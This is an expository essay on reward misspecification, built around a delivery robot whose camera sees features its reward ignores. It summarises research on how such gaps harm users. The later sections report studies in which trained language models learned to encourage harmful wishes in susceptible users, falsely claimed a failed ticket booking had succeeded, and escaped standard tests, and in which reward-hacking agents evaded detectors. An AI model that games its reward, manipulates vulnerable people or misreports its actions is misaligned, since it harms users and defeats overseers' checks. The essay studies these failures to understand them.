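# Value alignment when an agent observes features that the user's reward ignores

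## A user, a written reward and an agent that sees more

Value alignment is the problem of getting an artificial agent to act as the people it works for would want. People often direct such an agent with a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to better results. The agent then looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Every practical reward function leaves things out. When the agent can sense something its reward function omits, it may be able to act in ways that score well but that the person who wrote the reward would reject.

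The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents trained on rewards. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that receives observations from its environment, updates an internal state and chooses an action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Its goal is the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, meaning the average sum over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a policy that earns 8 half the time and 1 the other half has an expected reward of 4.5.

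The user is the person who writes the reward and for whom the agent acts. The written reward is the function the user gives the agent. The user's full preferences are how the user would rank outcomes if someone pointed out every relevant feature of them. Alignment would be easy if the written reward always matched the full preferences.

### The delivery robot

In case A, a robot carries parcels across a building. Its written reward is 10 for a delivery, minus 1 for every minute on the way. The trip takes 5 minutes through the hall. A shortcut through an office takes 2 minutes when people are at work there, because they hold the door open, and 9 minutes when the office is empty, because the robot has to get past a closed door. The office is occupied with probability 1/2, and the robot has a heat camera that shows whether anyone is there before it sets out. The user minds interruptions, so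 a trip through an occupied office is 12 worse for the user, in the same units as the reward, but the written reward leaves this out.

Occupancy is the ignored feature here because the agent can sense it but the written reward does not include it. It still affects the robot's score, since it changes the travel time. A robot that maximises the written reward can therefore use the camera to score higher, although the user never asked it to notice people.

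A blind policy does the same thing whatever the value of the ignored feature. The robot has two of these. Always taking the hall earns 10 − 5 = 5. Always taking the shortcut earns 8 when the office is occupied and 1 when it is empty, which averages 4.5. A blind robot takes the hall. A sighted policy may depend on the ignored feature, so the robot can take the shortcut when it detects people and the hall when it does not. That earns 8 in one case and 5 in the other, or 6.5 on average. The full set of policies is small enough to write out:

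| Policy | Written reward, office occupied | Written reward, office empty | Expected written reward | Expected worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the hall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always the shortcut | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Shortcut only when occupied | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut only when empty | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last column subtracts 12 whenever the robot drives through an occupied office. Under the sighted policy with the highest written reward, such a trip is worth 8 − 12 = −4 to the user, and the average over both cases is (−4 + 5)/2 = 0.5. Switching on the camera therefore raises the written reward from 5 to 6.5 but lowers the robot's value to the user from 5 to 0.5.

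In decision theory, the value of information is the gain in expected score from choosing after an observation instead of before it. If R(a, x) is the reward for route a when the office is in condition x, it equals E[max R(a, x)] − max E[R(a, x)], with each maximum taken over routes. For the robot, this is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, while the user loses 4.5 from the same observation.

If an interruption lowers the value to the user by c, the sighted robot is worth 6.5 − c/2, so the camera harms the user whenever c exceeds 3. Blindness doesn't always protect the user either. If the office is occupied more than four times in seven, the shortcut has a higher average reward than the hall, and even a blind robot would drive through the office every time. In case A the camera cannot benefit the user, because the best of the four policies for the user is always to take the hall, which needs no camera.

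Interrupting people is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes in something its written reward does not mention. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path because that is quicker. They point out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may in effect express indifference to all the others. The vase example does not depend on what the robot can see, since a robot that cannot detect vases might break just as many. In case A, however, the blind robot never interrupts anyone, and the harm starts only when the robot can see more.

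Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a more general reason to expect problems from an incomplete reward. In their model, the user cares about several attributes of the world, the reward covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. In their example, a content recommender's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Overall value rises at first, then falls as the system diverts resources from the attributes that its reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Their agent does harm by reallocating resources, whereas the delivery robot does harm through its choice of when to act, which requires no resources beyond a camera.

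### Why a reward leaves something out

When a written reward omits a feature that the agent observes, the user may be indifferent to the feature, may never have thought of it, or may care about how the agent uses it. The written reward is the same in all three cases.

A user's reward may ignore a feature because the user does not care about it. The user of the delivery robot presumably does not care what colour the corridor walls are, so a robot that steers by wall colour does nothing wrong. The user may also have overlooked the feature, which is the case most of the alignment literature addresses. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths on the way. She does not think of lava, so her reward leaves it out, and the robot drives into lava and is destroyed.

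It is hard to tell whether a person doesn't care about a feature or overlooked it, even with more evidence than a written reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this problem in robots that learn a reward from human demonstrations. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup over a table, concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and passes a laptop at varying distances. Either the laptop does not matter, or the person was too busy to attend to it. In the paper's model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), where φᵢ measures feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how closely the person attended to it. Because θᵢ and βᵢ appear only as a product, the feature drops out if either is zero, and more demonstrations of the same sort cannot show which one it was. The robot therefore asks for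 new demonstrations with the doubtful feature in mind.

A later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), sorts features into those that the person taught well, those that the teaching left underspecified and those irrelevant to the task. A language model uses a description of the task to estimate which features are irrelevant. This estimate relies on knowledge about what people tend to care about, which the demonstrations could not have supplied.

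Users may also leave a feature out deliberately or because they lack time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards with legal contracts, which omit things because nobody foresaw them, because drafting is expensive, because a term would be impossible to enforce, or because the parties plan to renegotiate. A contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday does not mention hurricanes or rot, but neither party concludes that rotten peas are acceptable. A designer who forgot about interruptions and one who judged them too much trouble to code leave the same gap in the reward, and in both cases the gap does not mean that the designer is indifferent to interruptions.

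A user may be content for an agent to have information but still object to how the agent uses it. The clearest examples come from work on privacy. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, on which information carries the norms of the setting where someone shared it, to AI systems with long-term memory. A person who mentions a medical condition while asking for health advice doesn't expect it to come up in a professional setting, even if they chose to switch the memory on. In a test case from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a user asks an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to turn a to-do list into a short update. The test designers had marked one item, a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy, as not for sharing. The agent was allowed to read the reminder, but it also put it in the update.

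The same objection could apply to the delivery robot. A user might welcome a heat camera that keeps the robot from colliding with people but object to the robot timing its routes by who is at their desk. A label such as "relevant" or "irrelevant" for occupancy would not capture that attitude, because it concerns which decisions the observation may influence.

### What the user knows

People write rewards based on what they believe about the agent. In the account of reward design in *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), the user has a behaviour in mind and picks a reward that would produce it if their beliefs about the robot and its surroundings were correct. The meaning of an omission from the reward therefore depends on what the user knew, and three conditions need to be distinguished.

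The user may be unaware of the feature. Schipper's (2014) survey of the formal literature, *Unawareness*, defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Someone who is unsure whether the office is occupied lacks information, while someone who is unaware of the matter has never considered the question. In Schipper's example, the owner of a firm knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off a share price of $100, but a possible buyer has never thought of a lawsuit. The buyer therefore leaves it out of the calculation entirely, rather than giving it a low probability.

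Schipper reproduces a short proof, due to Dekel and colleagues, that the standard models of knowledge cannot represent unawareness. In those models, a person knows anything that is true in every possible state of the world. The proof also assumes that people who are unaware of something are unaware of being unaware of it, that they do not know that they do not know it, and that nobody ever knows of a specific thing that they are unaware of it. Suppose a user is unaware of occupancy. By the first two assumptions, the user does not know that they do not know of their own unawareness. By the last, it is true in every state that the user does not know of it, so the user must know that they do not. This contradiction means that nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. An agent that assumes its user assigns some probability, however small, to every feature the agent can sense has therefore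 ruled out unawareness from the start.

Alternatively, the user knows about the feature but believes that the agent cannot sense it. Suppose the user of the delivery robot knows that people work in the office and dislikes interruptions, but does not know about the heat camera. This user can do the sum above, 5 against 4.5, conclude that the robot will keep to the hall, and see no need to mention interruptions. The written reward is adequate for a robot without the camera, but it fails here because the real robot senses more than the user expects.

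*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common mistake of this sort. It starts from the finding that people assume robots have a human field of view, more than 180 degrees, whereas the Pepper robot in its experiment sees about 54. In that experiment, 41 people guessed more accurately what the robot could see when visual markers showed its true field of view. Those people overestimated the robot, but case A needs a user who underestimates it. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, recounts a closer example. In April 2025 people began uploading photographs of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT, and the model often named the place correctly. Anyone who had posted such a picture earlier would have had little reason to think that it gave away a location. In such a case the agent partly infers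 the feature from correlates, other variables that it observes, instead of sensing the feature directly, much as a robot without a heat camera might go by the light under the office door.

Finally, the user may know about the feature and know that the agent can sense it. Leaving it out of the reward is then more likely to be deliberate. The user may even have written the reward assuming that the agent would use what it sees, and an agent that ignored the observation would then fail to do what the user expected.

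### Objectives and information

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose actions may depart from what the principal wants. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this framework to AI and distinguishes failures of objectives, where the formal target differs from the true goal, from failures of information, where the principal knows too little to assess or predict what the agent does. LaCroix also asks whose interests count, but that question does not arise with a single user. A user who has not heard of the heat camera faces a failure of information called adverse selection, in which the principal has an incomplete or misleading picture of the agent's capabilities before delegating the task. LaCroix argues that failures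 of information can occur even when the objective is perfectly specified. Case A does not support that claim, because a robot whose reward included the 12 would keep to the hall with or without the camera. It does show a failure of information keeping a failure of objectives in place, because a user who believes the robot is blind sees nothing in the reward to correct.

A human agent who knows more than the principal can say so, but does not always have a reason to. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a buyer who has not thought of all the costs a contractor might have. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, contractors with those costs mention them, since they would otherwise get no acceptable offer. If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no contractor mentions them. A robot that chooses both its actions and its messages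 to maximise the written reward resembles the contractors who keep quiet. If the user learned about the interruptions and added the missing penalty, the robot's best attainable score would fall from 6.5 to 5.

### Four views of what the agent should do

Four views divide the ground on what an agent should do with an observation that its written reward ignores:

- The agent should use everything it sees to score as well as it can on the written reward, and a user who dislikes the result should write a better one.
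- The agent should ignore what the reward ignores, and so choose among blind policies only.
- The agent should behave as the user expects, given what the user believes about its abilities and its surroundings.
- The agent should treat the omission as evidence about the user's full preferences, and act on its best estimate of those.

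## The view that the agent should use everything it sees

On this view, the user decides what counts as success, and the agent finds the best way to achieve it with whatever it can observe. The agent may use a feature even if the user's reward omits it.

People often delegate a task because they do not know the best way to do it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call a reward consequentialist if it scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. A designer can use such a reward to train an agent to cure cancer without knowing how to cure it. If the designer had to list in advance every observation the agent might use, they would need to know most of the method.

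Everyday requests work the same way. Suppose someone asks a navigation app for the fastest way to the station. The app detects from the movement of other phones that a football match has just ended beside one of the roads, so it picks a different road. The request mentioned neither football nor phones, but the user would be annoyed if the app had ignored the crowd. The crowd matters to them only because it affects how long the trip takes, and they want the app to account for it even if they hadn't thought of it themselves.

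### Why looking cannot lower the expected score

A short proof supports the view. Let R(a, x) be the reward for action a when the ignored feature has the value x. A blind agent has to choose one action for every x. Call its best choice a₀, so that its expected reward is E[R(a₀, x)] = max E[R(a, x)]. A sighted agent can choose again for each x, and a₀ is always among its options. For every x, therefore,

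max R(a, x) ≥ R(a₀, x).

Averaging both sides over x gives

E[max R(a, x)] ≥ E[R(a₀, x)] = max E[R(a, x)].

The difference between the two sides is the value of information. It is never negative, because an agent that looks can always do what it would have done without looking. The two sides are equal when a₀ is a best action whatever the agent sees, so an observation has value only if it would change what the agent does.

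The proof also covers unreliable observations, with R(a, x) replaced by the agent's expectation of that reward given the sensor reading. Suppose the delivery robot's heat camera is right with probability p, whether or not the office is occupied. When the camera detects people, the shortcut has an expected reward of 8p + (1 − p), which exceeds the hall's 5 only if p is above 4/7. A less reliable camera doesn't raise the expected reward, because the robot takes the hall whatever the camera shows. A camera that is right 80 per cent of the time raises the expected reward from 5 to 5.8.

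The result holds only if observing takes no time or resources, the agent's probabilities are right, and observing does not change the situation. If the office workers found out about the camera and started closing the door, the camera could leave the robot worse off.

If R represents the user's full preferences, the same proof shows that the camera cannot make the user worse off. The camera can help even a user who minds interruptions a little. If an interruption lowered a trip's value to the user by 2 instead of 12, a trip through an occupied office would be worth 8 − 2 = 6, which is still better than the hall. The user would then want the robot to take the shortcut when people are there, and a robot whose reward ignores interruptions would do exactly that. The camera would raise the robot's value to the user from 5 to 5.5. Blinding the robot would lose that 0.5 without preventing anything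 the user objects to on balance.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof is about whichever function the agent maximises. When that function is the written reward, looking cannot lower the expected written reward, but nothing follows about the user's full preferences. Let D(a, x) be the cost to the user that the written reward omits, so that the outcome is worth R(a, x) − D(a, x) to the user. The observation then changes the agent's worth to the user by

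the value of information − the increase in expected D.

The first term cannot be negative, but the proof puts no limit on the second. In case A the first term is 1.5 and the second is 12 × 1/2 = 6, so the user loses 6 − 1.5 = 4.5.

With an unreliable camera, the loss can come suddenly:

| Camera accuracy | What the robot does | Expected written reward | Expected worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
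| 0.55 | Always takes the hall | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | Shortcut when the camera detects people | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | Shortcut when the camera detects people | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Shortcut when the camera detects people | 6.5 | 0.5 |

As the camera improves, the written reward rises smoothly from 5. But the worth to the user drops from 5 to about 1.6 as soon as the camera's accuracy passes 4/7, because the robot then starts acting on what the camera shows and goes through the office on half of its trips. Someone who monitored only the written reward would see a small improvement.

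A similar gap can arise when developers train a language model on human preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an answer, s is a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the preference data, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. Training favours answers with a high r, some of which score well because of s. The paper gives a small example in which the true rate of acceptable answers falls even though the reward looked predictive before training.

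A defender of the view can reply that the fault is in the reward, not the observation. This is correct, since a robot whose reward included the right penalty could safely have any camera the user liked. But the reply doesn't address how much an omission from the reward can harm a user who has not yet corrected it.

### How much an omitted value can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the user's loss of utility has no limit. The world in their model has L attributes, s₁ to s_L. The user's utility U(s) rises with every attribute, and so does a cost function C(s). Shared resources limit the agent to states with C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The written reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of them. The agent moves the world gradually through possible states until the written reward approaches its highest possible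 value.

If this process converges, every omitted attribute must be at its lower bound, because otherwise the agent could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

Ignored attributes can fall to their minimum without causing a disaster. In the paper's example of a content recommender, overall utility is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the designers' best state sets all four to 5, for a total of 20. An agent that maximises the sum of only two attributes raises each of those to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at 0, for a total of about 14.1, which is roughly 30 per cent below the best total.

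The main theorem deals with attributes that can fall much further. Its condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the user is compact. In this setting, that roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if the following is true for every level u, every continuous reward that rises with some but not all of the attributes, and every omitted attribute: if that attribute's floor is low enough, an agent that fully maximises the reward will leave the user with utility no higher than u.

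The proof that the condition makes omissions costly has four steps:

1. Take all the possible states worth at least u to the user. Because this set is compact, one state in it has the highest written reward.
2. From that state, lower the omitted attribute a little and spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute. This is possible as long as the floor is low enough.
3. The written reward is now higher than in any state worth at least u, so the new state must be worth less than u.
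4. An agent that fully maximises the reward must eventually do better than every state worth at least u, which takes the user below u.

Since u can be any number, there is no level of utility that the user can count on.

The usual reason the condition holds is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility the user gains per unit of shared resources used to raise it. They show that the condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, and the amount of resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit never approaches zero.

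For example, suppose a robot divides its effort between deliveries d and quiet q, both measured from today's levels, and d + q cannot exceed 0. The user's utility is 2 − e^(−d) − e^(−q), which is 0 today. A robot rewarded only for deliveries will reduce quiet to its minimum. If that minimum is −3, the robot ends at d = 3 and q = −3, and utility is about −18. If the minimum is −5, utility is about −146. Additional deliveries can add no more than 1 to utility in total, while each further unit of quiet lost lowers utility by more than the last.

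The theorem assumes that the agent optimises without limit and that the reward never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the user can do better if the agent leaves alone the attributes the reward omits, or if the user keeps revising the reward.

### Rewards that mention everything

A user may need to do more than mention every attribute, although the theorem might suggest that this is enough. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) studies when it is harmful to maximise a simplified substitute for what people value, such as a step count in place of health. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth finds the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell insightful but too narrow, because every reward in it leaves something out completely. A simplified reward could respond to every attribute and still get the trade-offs between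 them wrong.

Cross and colleagues assume that the set of possible states is bounded and consider its frontier, the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that a reward increasing in every attribute can still drive the user's value down to some level η or lower if and only if at least one state on the frontier is worth η or less to the user. In their example, a restaurant trains an agent to increase both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction is on the frontier, so some reward that rises with both attributes leads the agent there.

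The delivery robot is a small example of this. Suppose the user improves the reward, as the view recommends, by adding a penalty for interruptions, but sets it at 2 instead of the correct 12. The robot still takes the shortcut when people are in the office, since 8 − 2 is more than 5. Any penalty below 3 leaves its behaviour unchanged, so the user gains nothing from the better reward.

A second result concerns how closely a reward must match the user's values overall. Cross and colleagues imagine a railway junction whose two switches allow four settings, one of which causes a crash. An agent could value the other three settings exactly as its designers do but value the crash most. This agent would pass a test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the settings.

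Cross and colleagues point out that they have shown only that such rewards exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe one of their own constructions, which adds a thin spike of reward at the worst possible state, as not particularly natural. An agent whose reward rises with every attribute at least ends up on the frontier, where no attribute can be raised without lowering another. Their results show that a reward can mention everything and still be unsafe, but they don't show how often a carefully written reward would fail.

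### Catastrophe and what the agent knows

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no uncertainty, so the agent has nothing to learn. Marklund and colleagues add uncertainty. In their model, the designer fixes the reward without knowing which environment the agent will face, and the agent chooses its policy after learning about that environment.

They compare a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the user's preferences with an agent that knows its environment thoroughly but maximises an arbitrary reward. The first is usually useless but harmless. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, falls over and stays there. The second is far more dangerous, since it can rearrange the world into something the user would hate. In their model, the danger comes from the agent's competence, specifically from what it has learned about its surroundings.

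Their first theorem sets a minimum on how much a safe reward must convey about the user's preferences:

bits needed ≥ (1/m) × KL(T, W).

Here T is the lowest value to the user that still counts as safe. W is the value the user could expect if the agent maximised the best reward written without knowledge of the user's preferences, plus half a standard deviation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. The number m is the greatest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. When m is small, any single good outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designer needs to write a reward that identifies many alternatives.

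Whether this minimum is a practical obstacle depends on the numbers. If T is 0.5, W is 0.01 and m is one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of them. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but people's preferences are highly patterned. An extension of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

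Another of their results, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, some reward combined with a suitable limit on optimisation does better than an uninformed policy, however little the designer can convey. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a policy close to an earlier one or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. On that interpretation, a reward that is good enough for an agent with limited information may be unsafe for one that knows more, which directly challenges the advice to use everything.

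It also matters what one compares the outcome with. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, observe that much of the theory measures an agent against the best possible result, and so cannot distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value, V₀, is what the user would have if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, V₁, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a Minecraft world in which a random block replaces every block of a carefully built city. For a degree η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

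V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀.

At η = 0, the user is as well off with the agent as without it, and at η = 1, the agent has left the world no better than an arbitrary one. By this measure, case A is mild, because the camera makes a useful robot almost useless but not catastrophic. If a missing delivery is worth 0 to the user, the sighted robot's average of 0.5 is still slightly better than having no robot. An interruption would have to reduce the user's reward by more than 13 before the user would be better off without the robot.

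### What sensing adds

The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Cross and colleagues concern values that the reward omits or misweights, and neither requires the agent to have a sensor. Two more difficulties arise when the agent can observe a feature that the reward ignores.

First, an omission can stay harmless as long as the agent lacks the information to exploit it, as in case A before the robot had a camera. A user who tested the robot thoroughly before that upgrade would have found nothing wrong.

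Second, a sighted policy can cause harm only under particular conditions. The robot with a perfect camera takes the hall whenever the office is empty, which is what the user wants. Someone who tested it only in the evenings would conclude that it was well behaved. The view relies on the user to notice a bad result and rewrite the reward, and such intermittent harm is harder to notice.

### Better observation under a wrong reward

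Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents score worse on the true reward when trained on a faulty one. They built nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one. Their main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

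Five of the nine faulty rewards led to a fall in the true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward fell suddenly as larger networks adopted a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the true aim was to keep journeys short, but the faulty reward measured average speed. Small networks slowed the other cars slightly to let a car join the motorway. Larger networks stopped the joining car, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

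The COVID-19 task was the only one in which Pan and colleagues varied what the agent could see. Each day, the agent received test results from a simulated population but not the true number of infections, and it could tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions. Its faulty reward counted infections and the severity of the restrictions, while the true reward also counted political cost. When they raised the rate of random testing, the agent got a more accurate picture of the epidemic, but the faulty reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

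This fits the worry about sensing, but it is weak evidence. The effect was small and came from a single task. The value-of-information result implies that an ideal agent's written reward would not fall with better testing, and would rise if the tests changed its decisions. Here the written reward did not clearly change, perhaps because training did not find the best use of the extra information. The tests also measured infections, which the reward did mention, so the agent was not observing an ignored feature. The experiment addresses the broader question of better observation under an incomplete reward.

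In the same simulator, the larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, before intensive care units had begun to fill, and so kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues note that such early action may be politically damaging, because the public sees strict rules and little sign of disease. A government might still welcome that tradeoff if someone explained it. The reward left out political effects, so it could not be used to decide whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

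Some of their results favour the view. In Riverraid, one of the altered rewards encouraged the agent to keep its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. More capable agents generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the ordinary game, although a few exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving. More ability helps with both the written reward and the true one when they favour the same behaviour.

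Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Every detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. A correction that depends on noticing the problem could therefore come late.

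### A model that singles out susceptible people

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to case A. It studies language models trained to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from the people who chat with them. The developer who chooses this reward corresponds to the user in case A. The reward ignores how easily a particular person can be influenced, but the model can often infer this from the conversation.

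The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the people and their approval or disapproval. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled those with the best and worst feedback, and trained the model to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst. They repeated this until approval stopped rising.

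In one setting, the simulated person told the model about a problem such as a temptation to use drugs. Susceptible people approved when the model encouraged the harmful wish, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and gave more sensible feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of the people were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible people were gullible.

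The value of information explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose that encouraging a harmful wish earns 1 from a susceptible person and −1 from anyone else, that ordinary advice earns 0, and that 2% of people are susceptible. A model that cannot tell people apart would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 by encouraging everyone, so it does better with ordinary advice. A model that can tell them apart averages 0.02 by encouraging only the susceptible. This gain is tiny, but the reward contains nothing to offset it. As with the delivery robot, the best policy is harmful only when the agent can observe the additional feature.

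Williams and colleagues make a related argument about paid annotators, the people AI companies hire to rate a model's answers. The model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. They did not test this argument experimentally. They could have isolated the effect of the observation by comparing models that could see the clues about each person with models that could not.

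The study is also limited because all the people were simulated, and the researchers call some of their scenarios unrealistic. The models are small by current standards, although similar harmful behaviour appeared when the team trained Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a harmful policy that depends on an ignored feature, without anyone telling the model to look for it.

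The problem was difficult to correct. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75 per cent of the training data, with little effect on the harmful conversations. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in one setting it made the misconduct harder to recognise. The model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the person could not see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, and to talk people out of booking when trained with it.

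The harm was also hard to detect. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible people scored no worse than the starting model on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A developer who relied on these tests would have had no reason to rewrite the reward. Another language model could recognise the more blatant cases when it read conversations like those used in training, but that check requires access to the training examples.

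## The view that the agent should ignore what the reward ignores

On this view, the agent should choose the blind policy that maximises the written reward. Observing something that is not in the written reward should never change what the agent does.

The best argument for the view starts from the fact that people usually judge a reward by the behaviour they see it produce or expect it to produce. The user of the delivery robot worked out that a robot without a heat camera would take the hall, and accepted the reward on that basis. A robot without the camera can follow only blind policies. A robot that has the camera but restricts itself to blind policies chooses from the same set by the same reward, so it also takes the hall. The user keeps the behaviour they approved, worth 5 to them, whatever sensors the manufacturer adds later.

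The restriction also keeps old tests valid, because a blind robot takes the same route in the evening as during office hours. One trip is enough to show which route it will take, although the effects of taking it may still vary.

Under this rule, the user loses the value of the information that the agent ignores. A navigation app that followed it would send the user into the football crowd. A defender of the view can reply that the user still gets what they approved, whereas a sighted agent could do worse than that by any amount. This reply assumes that the office does not fill up later, because even a blind robot takes the shortcut once people are there often enough.

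### How much to tell an agent that may be misaligned

Economists have studied how much information to give an agent whose aims may differ from one's own. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who chooses which facts about patients to reveal to an AI. The AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment, and the designer treats the patients whose probability of needing it, according to the report, is at least one half. The designer's payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The designer does not know whether the AI reports the truth or lies to do harm. Any lie must be consistent with what the designer already knows, such as the overall share of patients who need treatment.

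Suppose that 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals an attribute that divides them into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer earns 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. The designer cannot detect the lie, because two-thirds of 60 per cent is the expected 40 per cent, and so treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6. A designer who reveals nothing treats nobody and earns 0.

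As a compromise, the designer can reveal an attribute that singles out just under a fifth of the patients. The AI can then affect only those patients, so the designer gains or loses at most about 0.2. If the designer puts a weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best, full information is worth 0.4 − α, the compromise is worth 0.2 − 0.4α and no information is worth 0. Full information is best when α is below 1/3, the compromise is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and no information is best above 1/2. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the threshold of 1/2 holds generally in their main model, whatever share of patients needs treatment.

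This supports blindness only for a pessimistic designer. The misaligned AI in the model also aims to do harm, while the delivery robot disregards interruptions and causes them only when they save time. The robot's worst case is milder, so the argument for withholding information from it is weaker. The compromise still applies to the robot. If it could use its camera on one trip in ten, it would be worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.55 to the user in case A.

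Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, asks whether a principal always gains from a better-informed agent. One of Xu's examples is a social worker who sees an algorithm's risk score and decides whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment. Suppose the agency wants an investigation whenever the probability of maltreatment exceeds 0.3, but the worker finds investigations costly and opens one only above 0.5. At probability b, an investigation is worth b − 0.3 to the agency. The score puts the probability at 0.6, and the worker may know more:

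- With no further information, the worker investigates, which is worth 0.3 to the agency.
- If the worker's own knowledge moves the probability to 0.4 or 0.8, with equal chances, the worker drops the case at 0.4 although the agency would want it investigated. The agency gets half of 0.5, or 0.25.
- If that knowledge moves the probability to 0.2 or 1, the worker drops only cases that the agency would drop too. The agency gets half of 0.7, or 0.35.

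Xu proves that moderately informative knowledge can lower the value of delegating to an agent, because it can move his belief into the range where he and the principal want different things. Highly informative knowledge raises that value. If the principal is free to make the decision herself, a better-informed agent never leaves her worse off, since she can act as she would have without him.

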